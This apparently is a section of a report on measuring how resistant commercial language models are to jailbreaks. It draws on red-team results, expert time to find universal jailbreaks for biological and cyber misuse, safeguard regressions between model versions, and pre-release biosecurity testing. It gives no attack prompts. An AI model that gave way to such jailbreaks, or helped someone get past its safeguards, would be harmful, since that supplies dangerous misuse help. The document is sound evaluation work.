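| Promptfoo | Success rate before and during multi-turn attacks | GPT-5.2: 4.3%, rising to 78.5% |

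FAR.AI's results are good evidence that some commercial models were much harder to jailbreak than others in mid-2026, since all four were tested under identical conditions. The $300 figure is what a successful attack cost, but the $14,000 figure is only a lower bound, because nobody had found an attack that worked.

Gray Swan's rates look low partly because they cover a single attempt. Over 50 independent attempts, a rate of 1.4% could rise to as much as 51%, and a rate of 5.7% to as much as 95%. The rise to 78.5% in Promptfoo's result may reflect additional attempts as well as the effect of conversation.

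Outside testers have interests too. Gray Swan runs private evaluations for AI companies, although it says it pays for the public ones itself and keeps full editorial control (Gray Swan, 2026). Developers benefit from low attack success rates, while companies that sell protection benefit from high ones. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), for example, reports multi-turn success rates from about 26% to 93% on eight open-weight models and presents its findings as informing readers of "the value of professional AI security solutions". These interests are a reason to give more weight to tests that others can repeat, though they don't make the results wrong.

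### Expert time as a measure of robustness

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Such an attack works across a range of malicious requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The institute's testers found one in every system they had examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025.

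In one comparison, the institute looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Finding one took 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked similarly well.

Two searches are a small basis for measuring a trend. Suppose, as a simplification, that an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of searching. If two systems were equally strong, the probability that the second search would take at least $k$ times as long as the first is

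$$P(T_2\ge kT_1)=\frac{1}{1+k}$$

For $k=42$, the ratio of seven hours to 10 minutes, this is about 2.3%. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the true ratio could be far from 40. The 10 minutes also exclude the time spent inventing the attack, which was already public, whereas the tester had to develop a new attack for the later system.

The institute tested whole systems, so the longer search also does not show that training made the model itself more robust. The institute links the progress to several changes, including new safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Progress was much more limited for some providers, for topics other than biological misuse, and for open-weight models, whose users can easily remove the refusals and switch off any monitoring. More capable models were not reliably safer either. In data from a public attack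 competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in a later test, on cyber misuse, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The earlier test on biological misuse took seven hours, but the difference doesn't show that safeguards had weakened, because cyber and biological requests may differ in difficulty.

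Expert time is still a useful measure of an attacker's effort because people can compare it with a real budget. However, the time needed depends on the available tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can replace expert hours with computing time, a system may become cheaper to break even if its safeguards don't change.

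### Results for a model that keeps changing

Developers also change commercial systems between tests, sometimes in response to the results. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the institute reported its jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a version that users may never have had.

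A new model can also be less resistant to jailbreaks than the one it replaces. In November 2026, two months after GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and says that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries in response. The admission makes OpenAI's favourable results somewhat more credible, but the regressions mean that GPT-6 Astra's September scores can't be applied to its successor.

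Test results can change quickly before a model's release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of requests for help evading biological screening, made without a jailbreak. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access on 26 October and found that an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request, before the public release on 17 November. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the complete product would have missed the weakness in the model.
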